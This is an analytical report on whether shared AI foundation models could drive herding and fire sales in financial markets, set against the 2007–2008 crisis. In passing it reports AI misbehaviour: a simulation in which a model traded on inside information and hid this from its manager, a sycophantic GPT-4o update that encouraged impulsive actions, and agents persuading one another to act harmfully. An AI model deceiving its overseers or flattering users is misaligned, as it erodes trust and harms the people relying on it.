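| Main link tested | From a shared model or shared news to similar trades and wrong prices | From seeing others' trades to copying them | From similar views and rules to market-wide selling |
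| Assumed | Everyone reads the same commentary | Everyone has a separate signal | How similar views are, and which risk rules clients have |
| Emerges from the simulation | How alike models trade, and whether they believe the commentary | Whether models follow their signals or the crowd | How much views and rules each add to selling |

Ross and colleagues therefore contradict Hansen and Lee less than their conclusions suggest. AI traders may be reluctant to copy one another but still make the same trades because they have read the same thing. Kohli assumes the similarity of views reported by Ross and colleagues, so the low figure of 2.0 investors does not independently confirm their result.

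Kohli's split between views and automatic rules closely matches the two kinds of herding. Shared views lead to information-based herding in the looser sense, while Hansen and Lee test for it in the strict sense. Volatility targets and drawdown rules cause constraint-based herding. The multiplier from the VaR models also applies to these forced sales, but it stays small in Kohli's simulation because price impact grows more slowly than sale size.

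The two kinds are harder to separate when a language model itself determines the response to falling prices. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) recorded how three recent language models traded, then filled a simulated market with agents that behaved the same way. When 400 agents used a model that tended to sell as prices fell, a crash the size of the one in US shares in May 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. These agents sold without a separate risk rule forcing them to, but the effect was the same. A different model could have helped here, because the tendency to sell came from the model itself.

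Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the language model removed the effect in Wang and Saxena's simulation. Kohli's drawdown rule, also meant to limit losses, added to the selling because it makes every client who reaches the threshold sell at once.

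## What surveys, outages and faults show about AI in use

AI seems to do very little of the trading in real markets so far, whereas in a simulated market the researcher decides its share. Most large financial firms do now use AI for something. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times's account of a speech by Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, on 30 September 2026. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a worldwide survey, found that 81% of financial firms were adopting AI.

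### What firms use AI for

The most detailed recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% were using AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The figure was 75% in 2024, though a different set of firms answered. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems reported in the 2026 survey. Foundation models, a closely related category, made up only 17% of uses in the 2024 survey, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024).

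Few of these systems can trigger a trade. The table combines the UK figures with a list of banks' uses of AI. The list comes from EconoTimes's account of the European Central Bank's November study, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). The last column gives the most likely way for a shared error to affect prices.

| Use | How common | Route to market prices |
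|---|---|---|
| Coding and office work | The most common kinds of AI agent | Faulty code or analysis that staff later rely on |
| Automated customer messages | Agents at 16% of UK firms | Many customers move money after similar messages |
| Credit scoring and fraud detection | Growing use at banks | Banks refuse or accept the same borrowers |
| Support for staff decisions | Agents at 80% of UK firms | Staff act on similar analysis |
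| Executing trades | Agents at no more than 9% of UK firms, including plans for the next year | Direct |

The figures for agents cover only the 105 firms that completed the full survey, so 9% is about nine firms.

A credit-scoring error can do serious damage without a fire sale. If many banks wrongly judge the same borrowers to be safe, their loans will go bad together, much as mortgage securities with inflated ratings did. The losses would build up over years and would not appear in trading data until banks began to sell or stopped lending.

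### How much the systems decide for themselves

Only 2% of the firms in the full survey, or about two firms, had broadly autonomous agents, which can start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement. Another 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Lagarde cited a similar figure for asset managers, 5% of which said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Four of the largest traders, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting.

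These percentages give each firm equal weight, whatever its size. Almost half the UK firms reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of all systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Two firms with autonomous agents could be small insurers or two of the country's largest banks, and that difference would matter far more to markets than whether the figure was 2% or 4%. The firms also described their own systems, and may not all define autonomy the same way.

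Limited autonomy is only partly reassuring. Credit ratings had no autonomy, and people made the decisions to buy highly rated securities. A foundation model that helps staff make decisions at most firms could lead to information-based herding in the same way, though more slowly than if it placed the orders itself.

A system can also sell without discretion, by following a rule. In the UK survey, 46% of firms had agents that could act within predefined rules. Few firms expect agents to trade, so most of those actions can't be trades, but the volatility targets that caused much of the selling in Kohli's simulation are also predefined rules. To assess constraint-based herding, a supervisor would need to know which rules an agent applies and how many other firms apply similar ones.

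### How far firms depend on the same suppliers

Outside companies supplied 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey, up from 33% in 2024. For systems that firms rated highly material to their business, the share rose from 35% to 53%.

Highly material systems fell from 16% to 7% of all systems, but Wraight reports that their number increased. The total number of systems must therefore have more than doubled, and the number of highly material systems from outside suppliers must have risen by at least half. Some of this growth may be due to a change in the set of firms that responded.

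A system from an outside supplier isn't necessarily one that other banks use. The survey's best-known measure of concentration is that three providers account for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. That figure is a better guide to which firms would lose service together than to which would receive the same wrong answer. Two banks can rent computers from Microsoft and run different models on them, or one can rent from Microsoft and the other from Amazon and both run the same model.

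The 2024 survey measured this more directly. The three largest providers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* gives the same figures. If three companies had 44% of the model relationships, two relationships chosen at random would involve the same provider less than one time in five, however unevenly the three divided their share. Kohli's simulation used 0.66 for this probability, based on the chatbots that the public uses.

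This suggests that UK firms' models in 2024 were much more varied than Kohli's simulation assumed. But the count included many older and more specialised models, and generative AI has since become far more common. The count may also have missed some shared models, because two banks that bought research tools from different companies would count as having different providers even if both tools used the same foundation model.

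Firms often can't check this for themselves. Only 24% reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. The large banks that did better in the 2007–2008 crisis had examined the loans behind a rating instead of accepting it. A bank can compare a foundation model's answers with other evidence, but it can't inspect the training data as those banks inspected the loans.

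### When a model is unavailable

Researchers can use outages to measure dependence on a model, because many users lose access at once for reasons unrelated to share prices. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, compared trading in US shares during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Volume fell significantly during the outages. It fell more for companies that had released news just before or during an outage, as one would expect if investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news.

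Outages may be more likely when many people are using the service, perhaps because there is a lot of news. Since busy news days usually bring more trading, this would tend to hide the fall in volume rather than create it.

The study is good evidence that enough investors relied on one company's product to affect the market, but it doesn't show that they were trading in the same direction. Volume counts a purchase and the matching sale as one trade, so it would fall whether ChatGPT's users had mostly been trading with one another or had all been buying from other people. Price impact and the variance of returns also fell during outages. Cheng, Lin and Zhao took this as a sign that informed trading had declined, but it could also mean that fewer people were pushing prices the same way. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing whether the gap between purchases and sales by the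 investors most likely to use ChatGPT shrinks during outages.

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced a temporary ban on ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI with those less exposed. The shares of the more exposed companies returned about 9% less during the ban. Bid-ask spreads, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell, also widened, which suggests that investors found it harder to judge what shares were worth.

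The 9% is surprisingly large for four weeks without a chatbot that was then four months old. Investors may have feared stricter regulation of AI in Italy, or other news may have hurt the same companies. People in Italy could bypass the block with software that disguised their location, and foreign investors in Italian shares never lost access. The returns mainly reflect what investors thought the ban would do to companies' business. The wider spreads are more relevant because they concern the investors' own use of AI, but they don't show whether ChatGPT had been making those investors agree.

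A more recent interruption affected much stronger models. In June 2026 a US export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, which abruptly cut off European users. According to Lagarde, the provider restored one model within weeks, but only organisations vetted by the US administration could use the other. A study comparing European firms that relied on these models with similar firms that did not could show how much dependence has grown since 2023.

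Losing access to a model can harm a market even if every answer the model gave was sound. If traders use it to decide what a share is worth, an outage during a sell-off could keep buyers away. In August 2007, quantitative funds' losses seem to have grown partly because market-makers withdrew. But users notice at once when a service is down, and can switch to another model or do without one.

### When a model is wrong

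A model that gives bad answers while appearing to work normally is closer to what regulators fear, because firms may keep acting on its output. Providers have accidentally introduced such faults in well-documented cases.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened other signals that kept the tendency in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

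The update reached a very large number of people within days, but it wouldn't necessarily have made them trade alike. An agreeable model encourages an optimist to buy and a pessimist to sell. In a calm market, where opinions differ, the fault might increase trading without moving prices much. In a panic, when most users already want to sell, it would encourage nearly all of them to sell.

Anthropic's faults later that year spread less evenly. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping errors in the systems that run its Claude models. From 5 August, one error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed the work, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters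 in answers to English questions. The third made some servers choose the next word incorrectly.

If a hundred firms had each sent one request in the worst hour, about 16 would have reached the wrong servers, although all hundred were using the same model. The cloud provider also mattered, since the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service. Firms that use the same foundation model therefore won't necessarily suffer the same fault together, and using one cloud provider can expose them to wrong answers as well as lost service.

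This unevenness also made the problem harder to find. Users on different systems reported different symptoms, and Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The routing error lasted about a month before Anthropic corrected it. By comparison, the quantitative funds' losses and much of their recovery took place within one week in 2007. A bank that waited for its supplier to confirm such a fault could act far too late.

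During an outage, a bank with a backup supplier can switch to it. To catch errors in the main supplier's model, the bank has to run both models and investigate when they disagree, which costs more and fails when both make the same mistake.

Systems that companies developed separately sometimes fail the same people. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial systems for recognising speech, emotions in faces and the sentiment of a text, from companies such as Google and Amazon. The systems were all right or all wrong about the same person more often than they would be if their errors were independent. When a company improved its system between 2020 and 2022, the improvement seldom helped the people whom all the other systems also failed.

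As with the tests of language models, part of this result may reflect inputs that are hard for any system. These systems also predate today's foundation models. The lack of improvement still matters to banks because it suggests that a supplier can make its model more accurate on average without fixing many of the cases where a second supplier's model would also fail.

Current UK rules are better suited to outages, such as a failed data centre, than to errors, such as a model that stays online but misvalues government bonds. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, which brings them under the direct oversight of financial regulators. All four were designated as cloud providers, and Wraight notes that the oversight is limited to resilience. Banks remain responsible for checking what they buy.

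### What the lack of market cases can show

The press accounts of Lagarde's speech, the UK survey and the European Central Bank study mention no market episode traced to a shared foundation model. Lagarde relied on simulations for evidence of how AI behaves in trading, including one in which a model acted on inside information and hid this from its manager. The June suspension was a real event, but it made the model unavailable and did not involve errors in its output. These accounts are not a history of market disturbances, so they can't rule out such an episode.

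Even a clean record would say little about the risk. Suppose we knew for certain that there had been no such episode in the four years since ChatGPT's release, and that episodes strike at random at a constant average rate λ per year. The chance of four years without one is

e^(−4λ)

which is 5% when λ is 0.75. A rate of one episode every 16 months would therefore be only just inconsistent with the record by the usual statistical standard. The rate also hasn't been constant, because firms used AI much less in 2023 than they do now.

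So few AI systems are allowed to trade that people would predict a quiet record so far whether or not they expect AI to cause joint selling. In Kohli's simulation, advisers managing 1% of the market caused a five-day fall of about 0.6% in their worst 1% of periods. Share prices that typically move 1% a day move about 2.2% over five days (1% × √5) without AI, so nobody would notice an extra 0.6% from prices alone. A quiet record is better evidence against the claim that AI had already made markets fragile by 2026 than against the prediction that it will do so once firms delegate more.

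A small episode might also have happened without anyone identifying its cause. Even for August 2007, Khandani and Lo couldn't test the effect of shared risk software because they didn't know which funds used it. Today's surveys wouldn't provide that kind of information about AI models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) published only anonymised totals, which can't link a firm's model to its trades. The European Central Bank study called for better data on AI use, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still in the early stages of monitoring it. To trace a future sell-off to a shared model, supervisors would need to know which model and version each firm was using that day, what it recommended, and whether the firm's limits allowed it to ignore the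 advice.

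## What changes when the shared model adapts

A foundation model is adaptive, meaning its output varies with context, new data, retraining or reasoning about what others will do. Its behaviour can change from month to month, or even from one question to the next, so supervisors would need to know which version each firm was using. A bank's VaR model adapted much more narrowly, because new market data changed the figure but not the formula.

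| | Bank's VaR model, 2007–2008 | Foundation model | Likely effect on joint action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of reaction | Months at most large banks | Seconds or minutes, if the firm lets it act | More sales at once, but also faster buying after small shocks |
| Learning from its own effects | Sales raise volatility, which raises VaR | Developers may retrain it on prices its users moved | Can reinforce a shared habit or correct it |
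| Updates | Each bank on its own schedule | One provider changes the model for many users | Many firms change course together |
| Reasoning about other users | None | Can forecast what they will do | A race to sell first, or shared restraint |
| Response to a firm's data and instructions | Figures differ, but all rise with volatility | Can advise one firm to buy and another to sell | Less joint action |

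### Speed and the arrival of buyers

Speed matters because buyers need time to arrive. Suppose ten banks must each sell 30 of an asset, and new buyers can take 30 a day at the current price. If the banks use slow models and their sales are spread evenly over ten days, the buyers can take everything. If the banks use fast models and try to sell all 300 on the first day, 270 has no buyer at the current price. With the price impact from the earlier ten-bank example, that excess lowers the price by 2.7%, even though the banks sell the same total in both cases.

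Large banks' VaR figures changed over months during the crisis, and even the faster GARCH models updated their forecasts only once a day. Danielsson and Uthemann argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) that AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. This is a prediction, and few firms let AI trade yet. In Kohli's simulation, spreading trades over five days reduced market-wide selling, which supports the direction of the predicted effect.

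Danielsson and Uthemann also expect crises to become more severe. In their account, AI gives firms a clearer signal of approaching trouble, draws on common information and acts quickly. Their model has a threshold for a crisis that is proportional to

(1 − μ) × p + μ

where μ is the share of AI investors and p is less than 1. AI investors therefore count in full and other investors only in part. If p is 0.5, moving from no AI investors to only AI investors doubles the threshold, so a crisis can start under conditions that the market would otherwise have survived.

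Danielsson accepts that AI also calms small shocks, because when a shock is not too serious, a firm does best to absorb it or even trade against it. A market with many AI traders could therefore have fewer bad days but worse crises, and supervisors would learn little from a long calm period about how the traders would react to a large shock.

### The choice to run or stay

When a shock hits, a firm can run, selling assets and withdrawing credit, or stay. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that running is right if a crisis follows and wrong if it doesn't. But whether a crisis follows depends on how many other firms run. The table shows one firm's result in millions of dollars, using illustrative figures.

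| | Most other firms stay | Most other firms run |
|---|---|---|
| This firm runs | −5 | −15 |
| This firm stays | 0 | −40 |

A firm that runs alone loses 5 by selling at a discount for no good reason. If most firms run, joining them costs 15, but staying costs 40. Let q be the chance that most others run. Running has the smaller expected loss when

5 + 10q < 40q

or when q is more than one in six. A firm can therefore think a run unlikely and still have good reason to start selling.

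The faster a firm can sell, the less suspicion of a run it needs to justify selling. A slow firm that would lose 30 by selling into a run should sell only when q is above about 33%. A fast firm that would lose only 8 should sell once q passes about 14%. But if all firms buy equally fast models, none can sell ahead of the others, and their sales now arrive together.

Selling early is an advantage with or without AI. In March 2021 the investment firm Archegos failed to meet margin calls from several banks. Danielsson notes that Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved first and lost little, while the slowest, Credit Suisse and Nomura, lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion. A model trained on this episode could reasonably recommend selling quickly next time.

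Official support can change a firm's best choice. If a central bank has promised to lend against the asset, so that a firm that stays loses no more than 10 in a run, staying is better in both columns. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that support committed in advance can rule out the bad outcome. Support that officials still have to arrange may come too late for a crisis that lasts hours, and Danielsson warns that an AI expecting no timely help is more likely to run.

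### Would a model aware of the danger hold back?

A capable model could work out that a rush to sell would hurt every firm, including its own user. There is reason to hope that it would therefore recommend staying, because with the figures above, no firm loses anything if they all stay, and none can do better by running alone. But staying makes sense for a firm only if it is at least five-sixths sure that the others will stay too. Knowing how bad a run would be doesn't provide that confidence, and may reduce it, because the other firms have the same reason to be afraid.

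Selling first can also be the best choice whatever the others do. Suppose the bad news is true and a firm that stays will lose 10 even if nobody panics.

| | Most other firms stay | Most other firms run |
|---|---|---|
| This firm runs | −5 | −15 |
| This firm stays | −10 | −40 |

Running now costs a firm less whether the others run or stay, so it should run even if it is certain that they will stay. When all the firms follow this reasoning, each loses 15, although each would have lost only 10 if they had all stayed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a firm that understands it still does best by selling. Understanding it helps a firm at a binding limit even less, because that firm has to sell anyway.

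Sharing a model could, in principle, offer a way out. If every firm used the same model and always received the same answer, the model would in effect be choosing whether every firm lost 10 or 15, so it should recommend staying. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can reach such outcomes. They gave thirteen language models one-off games without communication, and told each model only that the other players were running the same model. A score of 0 matched the worst equilibrium in which the players behave alike, and a score of 1 was the best joint result.

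Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and two other types, and higher in the others. Two copies of a strong model can therefore do better than we would expect from ordinary self-interest, even though each copy was instructed to maximise its own reward.

Results were much worse in larger groups. With four to six players and three possible actions, almost every model scored below 0 in almost every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of these tests because of the cost, so we don't know whether they would have done better. Several smaller models also did very badly in two-player games where the players had to choose different actions, because both copies tended to choose the same one. This tendency matters in a sell-off, when the market needs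 some firms to buy.

A bank's model would face a harder problem than the models in these games. It would have instructions to protect the bank and usually no information about which models other firms used. If users of one model held 60% of an asset and none of them sold, the owners of the other 40% still could. The firms that had kept the asset would then bear the largest losses.

Another experiment shows how a model can start following a trend because it expects others to. In *Machine Spirits*, six AI forecasters predicted the price of an asset with a fundamental value of 60. Higher forecasts raised the price, and accurate forecasts earned more. Six copies of Gemini-3-Flash always predicted 60. But when one copy was grouped with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that reliably produced bubbles, the Gemini copy soon stopped predicting 60 and followed the trend. Its written explanations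 referred to what the other forecasters were likely to predict.

Switching to following the trend was a sensible response for Gemini-3-Flash, but it made the market less stable. Gemini-3-Flash earned more than the Qwen forecasters, while bubbles rose a little faster and collapsed faster than in a market of six Qwen copies. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend when it was the sixth forecaster, but more cautiously. It earned less, and bubbles took about 9 rounds to peak instead of 6 or 7.

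Mixing more models didn't reliably prevent bubbles. In a market with six different models, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six produced them when trading with their own copies. Markets with a single model were mostly consistent from one run to the next, whether stable or not. A supervisor who encouraged variety might therefore prevent some joint errors but find the market harder to predict.

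### Copies of one model facing a run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, placed AI investors in a mutual fund that could suffer a run. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can act. Each can redeem now and receive 1, or stay and receive a later payment. The fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, so redemptions hurt those who stay. If W investors redeem, each remaining investor receives

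2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 investors redeem and about 0.79 if 29 do. Below 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do, and above about 0.77 staying is best. Between these values, investors should stay if they expect enough of the others to stay.

In the first experiments, the 30 investors were separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 language model with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. When one choice was clearly best, they all made it. In the middle range, some stayed and others redeemed. In their written reasoning, some expected the rest to stay, while others assumed even odds or prepared for the worst. Anand and colleagues attribute these differences to tiny numerical variations between runs of the model, which were enough to produce different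 reasonable beliefs.

This is good evidence that firms with the same model, and even the same data, won't always act alike. But these differences in behavior protect firms only when decisions are close, and they make the outcome harder to predict. For example, when θ is 0.6, an investor who expects 15 others to redeem should stay, but one who expects 25 should redeem.

The copies became more consistent when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. Every copy now redeemed if its estimate fell below a cutoff, which is about 0.57 in theory, and expected the other investors to do the same. In a round with θ at 0.55, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed.

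More accurate estimates make this rule more dangerous because, as Danielsson and Uthemann argue, better information can make a run more abrupt even when nobody has made a mistake. If each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.05, theory predicts that a fall in θ from 0.59 to 0.56 will raise the share of investors who redeem from about 32% to 62%. With a maximum error of 0.01, the same fall raises it from zero to 100%. The language models' behavior closely matched the theory at both levels of accuracy.

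Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a method already common in algorithmic trading. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random, less often as training continues. After each round, it moves the chosen action's score partway towards the reward it received.

After 500,000 rounds, the Q-learning investors coordinated very well. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. Anand and colleagues then added default risk, so that an investor who stayed received the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This didn't change the average payoff, and the language models behaved much as before. But the Q-learning investors redeemed far too often, including when θ was above 0.77.

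The scoring rule explains why:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × reward

Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying pays 2 in four rounds out of five, so its score should be around 1.6. Five defaults in a row would reduce that to 1.6 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of this in any five rounds is about 1 in 3,000, but training runs for many rounds. The program then redeems and gets no new data on what staying would have paid. Late in training, it rarely tries staying again, so it may never correct the mistake.

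Slower learning delayed the shift towards redeeming, and smaller losses in a default reduced it. When estimates were noisy but there was no default risk, the Q-learning investors still redeemed too often, though only some of them did so at the same time. Small differences in their information were enough to prevent a complete run.

A bank's VaR model couldn't have developed this bias, because it kept receiving market prices for assets the bank had sold. Foundation models don't usually learn from each trade either, so the Q-learning result would apply to them mainly if developers or banks trained them on the outcomes of the models' own trading decisions.

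### Learning from prices the model moved

When a shared model is retrained, it could also learn from its users' effect on the market. Suppose the model predicts that a bond's price will fall, its users sell, and their sales push the price down. If the developer trains the next version on those prices, the prediction will look correct and the new version may repeat it more confidently. Danielsson describes AI systems that similarly train one another through market moves, without communicating. They could learn to absorb shocks together as well as to amplify them.

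VaR's feedback loop was simpler, because it could raise a bank's estimate of risk but couldn't teach the bank a new trading strategy.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, have tried to estimate the new effect. In their model, losses grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − r)

where r rises with the share of investors using AI, the similarity of their signals and the feedback from predictions to outcomes. This has the same form as the fire-sale multiplier. Without the feedback, r is zero, and similar signals make prices more volatile without amplifying losses. That result depends on leaving out VaR limits and margin calls, which can amplify losses without any learning.

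Meng and Chen estimate r at 0.15 to 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. These figures are uncertain because they inferred AI use largely from the growing similarity of investment managers' holdings between 2013 and 2024, and holdings can become similar for other reasons. They also estimated the feedback from how long prices stayed away from estimated fundamental values, which doesn't show that AI predictions kept prices there.

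Meng and Chen also tried to distinguish shared signals from forced sales. They argued that if borrowing were the main cause, firms would have to sell at different speeds in a crisis and their returns would spread out. The spread hardly changed among firms they classed as AI users but rose by 41% among the others. This fits shared signals, but the AI users may have borrowed less or held more similar shares. The data are also quarterly and cover few crises.

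The number of learning traders may matter too. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino in which learning traders behaved almost as economic theory recommends when there were only a few of them. When there were many, their trial and error and their reactions to one another made the market less stable. A bank that tested one such system in isolation could miss this problem.

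### Following one another under stress

Agents don't need a common model to move together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* considers agents that share neither a model nor a common source of error, but respond to one another's behaviour. Applied to selling, its equation is

an agent's sales = its own reasons to sell + λ × the others' average sales

where λ is how much the agent defers to the others. In a large group, average sales equal the average of the agents' own reasons divided by (1 − λ). Suppose those reasons would lead to average sales of 1. If λ is 0.2 in calm markets, the agents sell 1.25 on average. If it rises to 0.6 under stress, they sell 2.5, twice as much, although their own reasons haven't changed.

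Adding more agents doesn't remove this jump, because their individual differences average out but they all become more deferential at the same time. Giving every firm a different model doesn't remove it either. The effect requires some tendency to sell, because deference has nothing to multiply if the agents' own reasons to buy and sell cancel out.

The monograph describes rising deference under stress as a conjecture, and no experiment has tested it. Hansen and Lee's language models herded less than people did, which suggests that λ may normally be low. When given explicit guidance on maximising profit, the models began to follow the crowd, but they still passed up most of the opportunities to profit by doing so. A firm can therefore change λ through the instructions it writes. Dividing agents into separate groups would help only if the groups came under stress at different times, which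 is unlikely when a whole market is falling.

Agents that can message one another create a further risk. In one of the monograph's examples, an affected agent passes a fault to an average of 0.8 others through technical links and persuades another 0.4 to take the same harmful action. The problem would die out if it spread by either route alone, but together the routes reach 1.2 agents for each one affected, so it can spread widely. This assumes that an agent persuaded to act can also pass on the technical fault. If it can pass on only the message, the problem still dies out.

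### One update for many users

Banks revised their VaR models and loaded new market data on different schedules, whereas a provider can change a foundation model for many customers at once. Some faulty updates have reached customers despite testing.

Suppose each of a hundred firms has a 1% chance of receiving a faulty update in a given month. If each firm's model is updated independently, an average of one firm is affected per month, and the chance that ten or more are affected in the same month is less than one in a million. If they all share one update, the average is the same, but every firm is affected about one month in a hundred. The provider can then repair the fault for all of them at once, which helps if it finds the problem before the firms have traded.

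Even an update that improves the model could make firms sell at the same time. If a new version correctly values a bond 5% below the old version's estimate, every firm that follows it will want to own less of that bond. Firms with separate models would probably discover the overvaluation at different times. Letting firms keep the old version for a while could spread out the selling, but those that kept it would also keep its error for longer.

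The closest counterpart in the crisis to a model update is a rating downgrade, which affected every investor and rule that relied on the rating. An update to a foundation model could have a wider effect because it may change the model's advice on many kinds of assets, including some the provider never meant to affect.

### A firm's own data and instructions

A bank's VaR depended partly on its own positions, but a rise in volatility pushed every bank's figure in the same direction. Two firms that use the same foundation model, however, can get opposite advice in the same market. A pension fund with cash might get advice to buy a bond, while a heavily indebted hedge fund gets advice to sell it. Their trades may then hardly move the price, as in the earlier example of banks that held opposite positions.

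A model's choices can depend on a problem's wording as well as its facts. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of a fund and called the choices Action A and Action B, fewer copies of the language model chose the action equivalent to redeeming. The researchers suspect that financial language brings out caution the model learned in preference training. Two banks using the same model could therefore get different advice on the same problem because their staff described it differently.

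Firms may not differ enough for this to help. Danielsson points out that they buy data from the same few vendors, including Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P. Ross and colleagues found that a common stream of false comments could mislead every trader in a simulated market. Public prices and news could outweigh firms' private data just when every firm is watching the same market fall. Nobody has measured how much a shared model's advice varies between real firms because of their different data and instructions.

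Instructions could also become a common rule. *Dissecting AI Trading* found that AI traders rely heavily on recent returns when forecasting prices, and it suggests that regulators could place safeguards in the traders' instructions. A common instruction to consider fundamental value might discourage traders from selling because prices have fallen. But if they were all told to sell after a 10% loss, they would sell as prices fell, much as firms did in the crisis when their limits forced them to.

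### How the differences bear on 2007–2008

The lesson of the quantitative funds' losses in August 2007 applies more strongly if the shared model adapts quickly. Fast adaptation also removes a protection that banks had partly by accident, because their VaR figures reacted too slowly to make them all sell suddenly. Giving every firm the same updates strengthens the lesson of the credit ratings. The case may also be stronger if the model learns from prices it has moved, but the evidence for this is still mostly theoretical.

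A foundation model responds to each firm's data and instructions, which weakens the comparison with VaR. A VaR limit can only restrict a position, whereas a foundation model can also identify an underpriced asset and recommend that a firm with cash buy it. Copies of one model can even give different answers when they have the same information. But the answers are likely to vary least when the right choice for each firm is obvious, and varied answers can't help a firm whose lender has withdrawn its loan.

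Unlike a VaR formula or a credit rating, a foundation model can reason about the other firms that use it. Lenders and fund managers tried to anticipate one another during the crisis, so the race to exit first is not new. But a foundation model could influence the expectations of many firms at once, and the firms' AI agents could then try to persuade one another directly. Records from 2007–2008 can't show whether that would lead to restraint or a faster run, and experiments so far have produced both.
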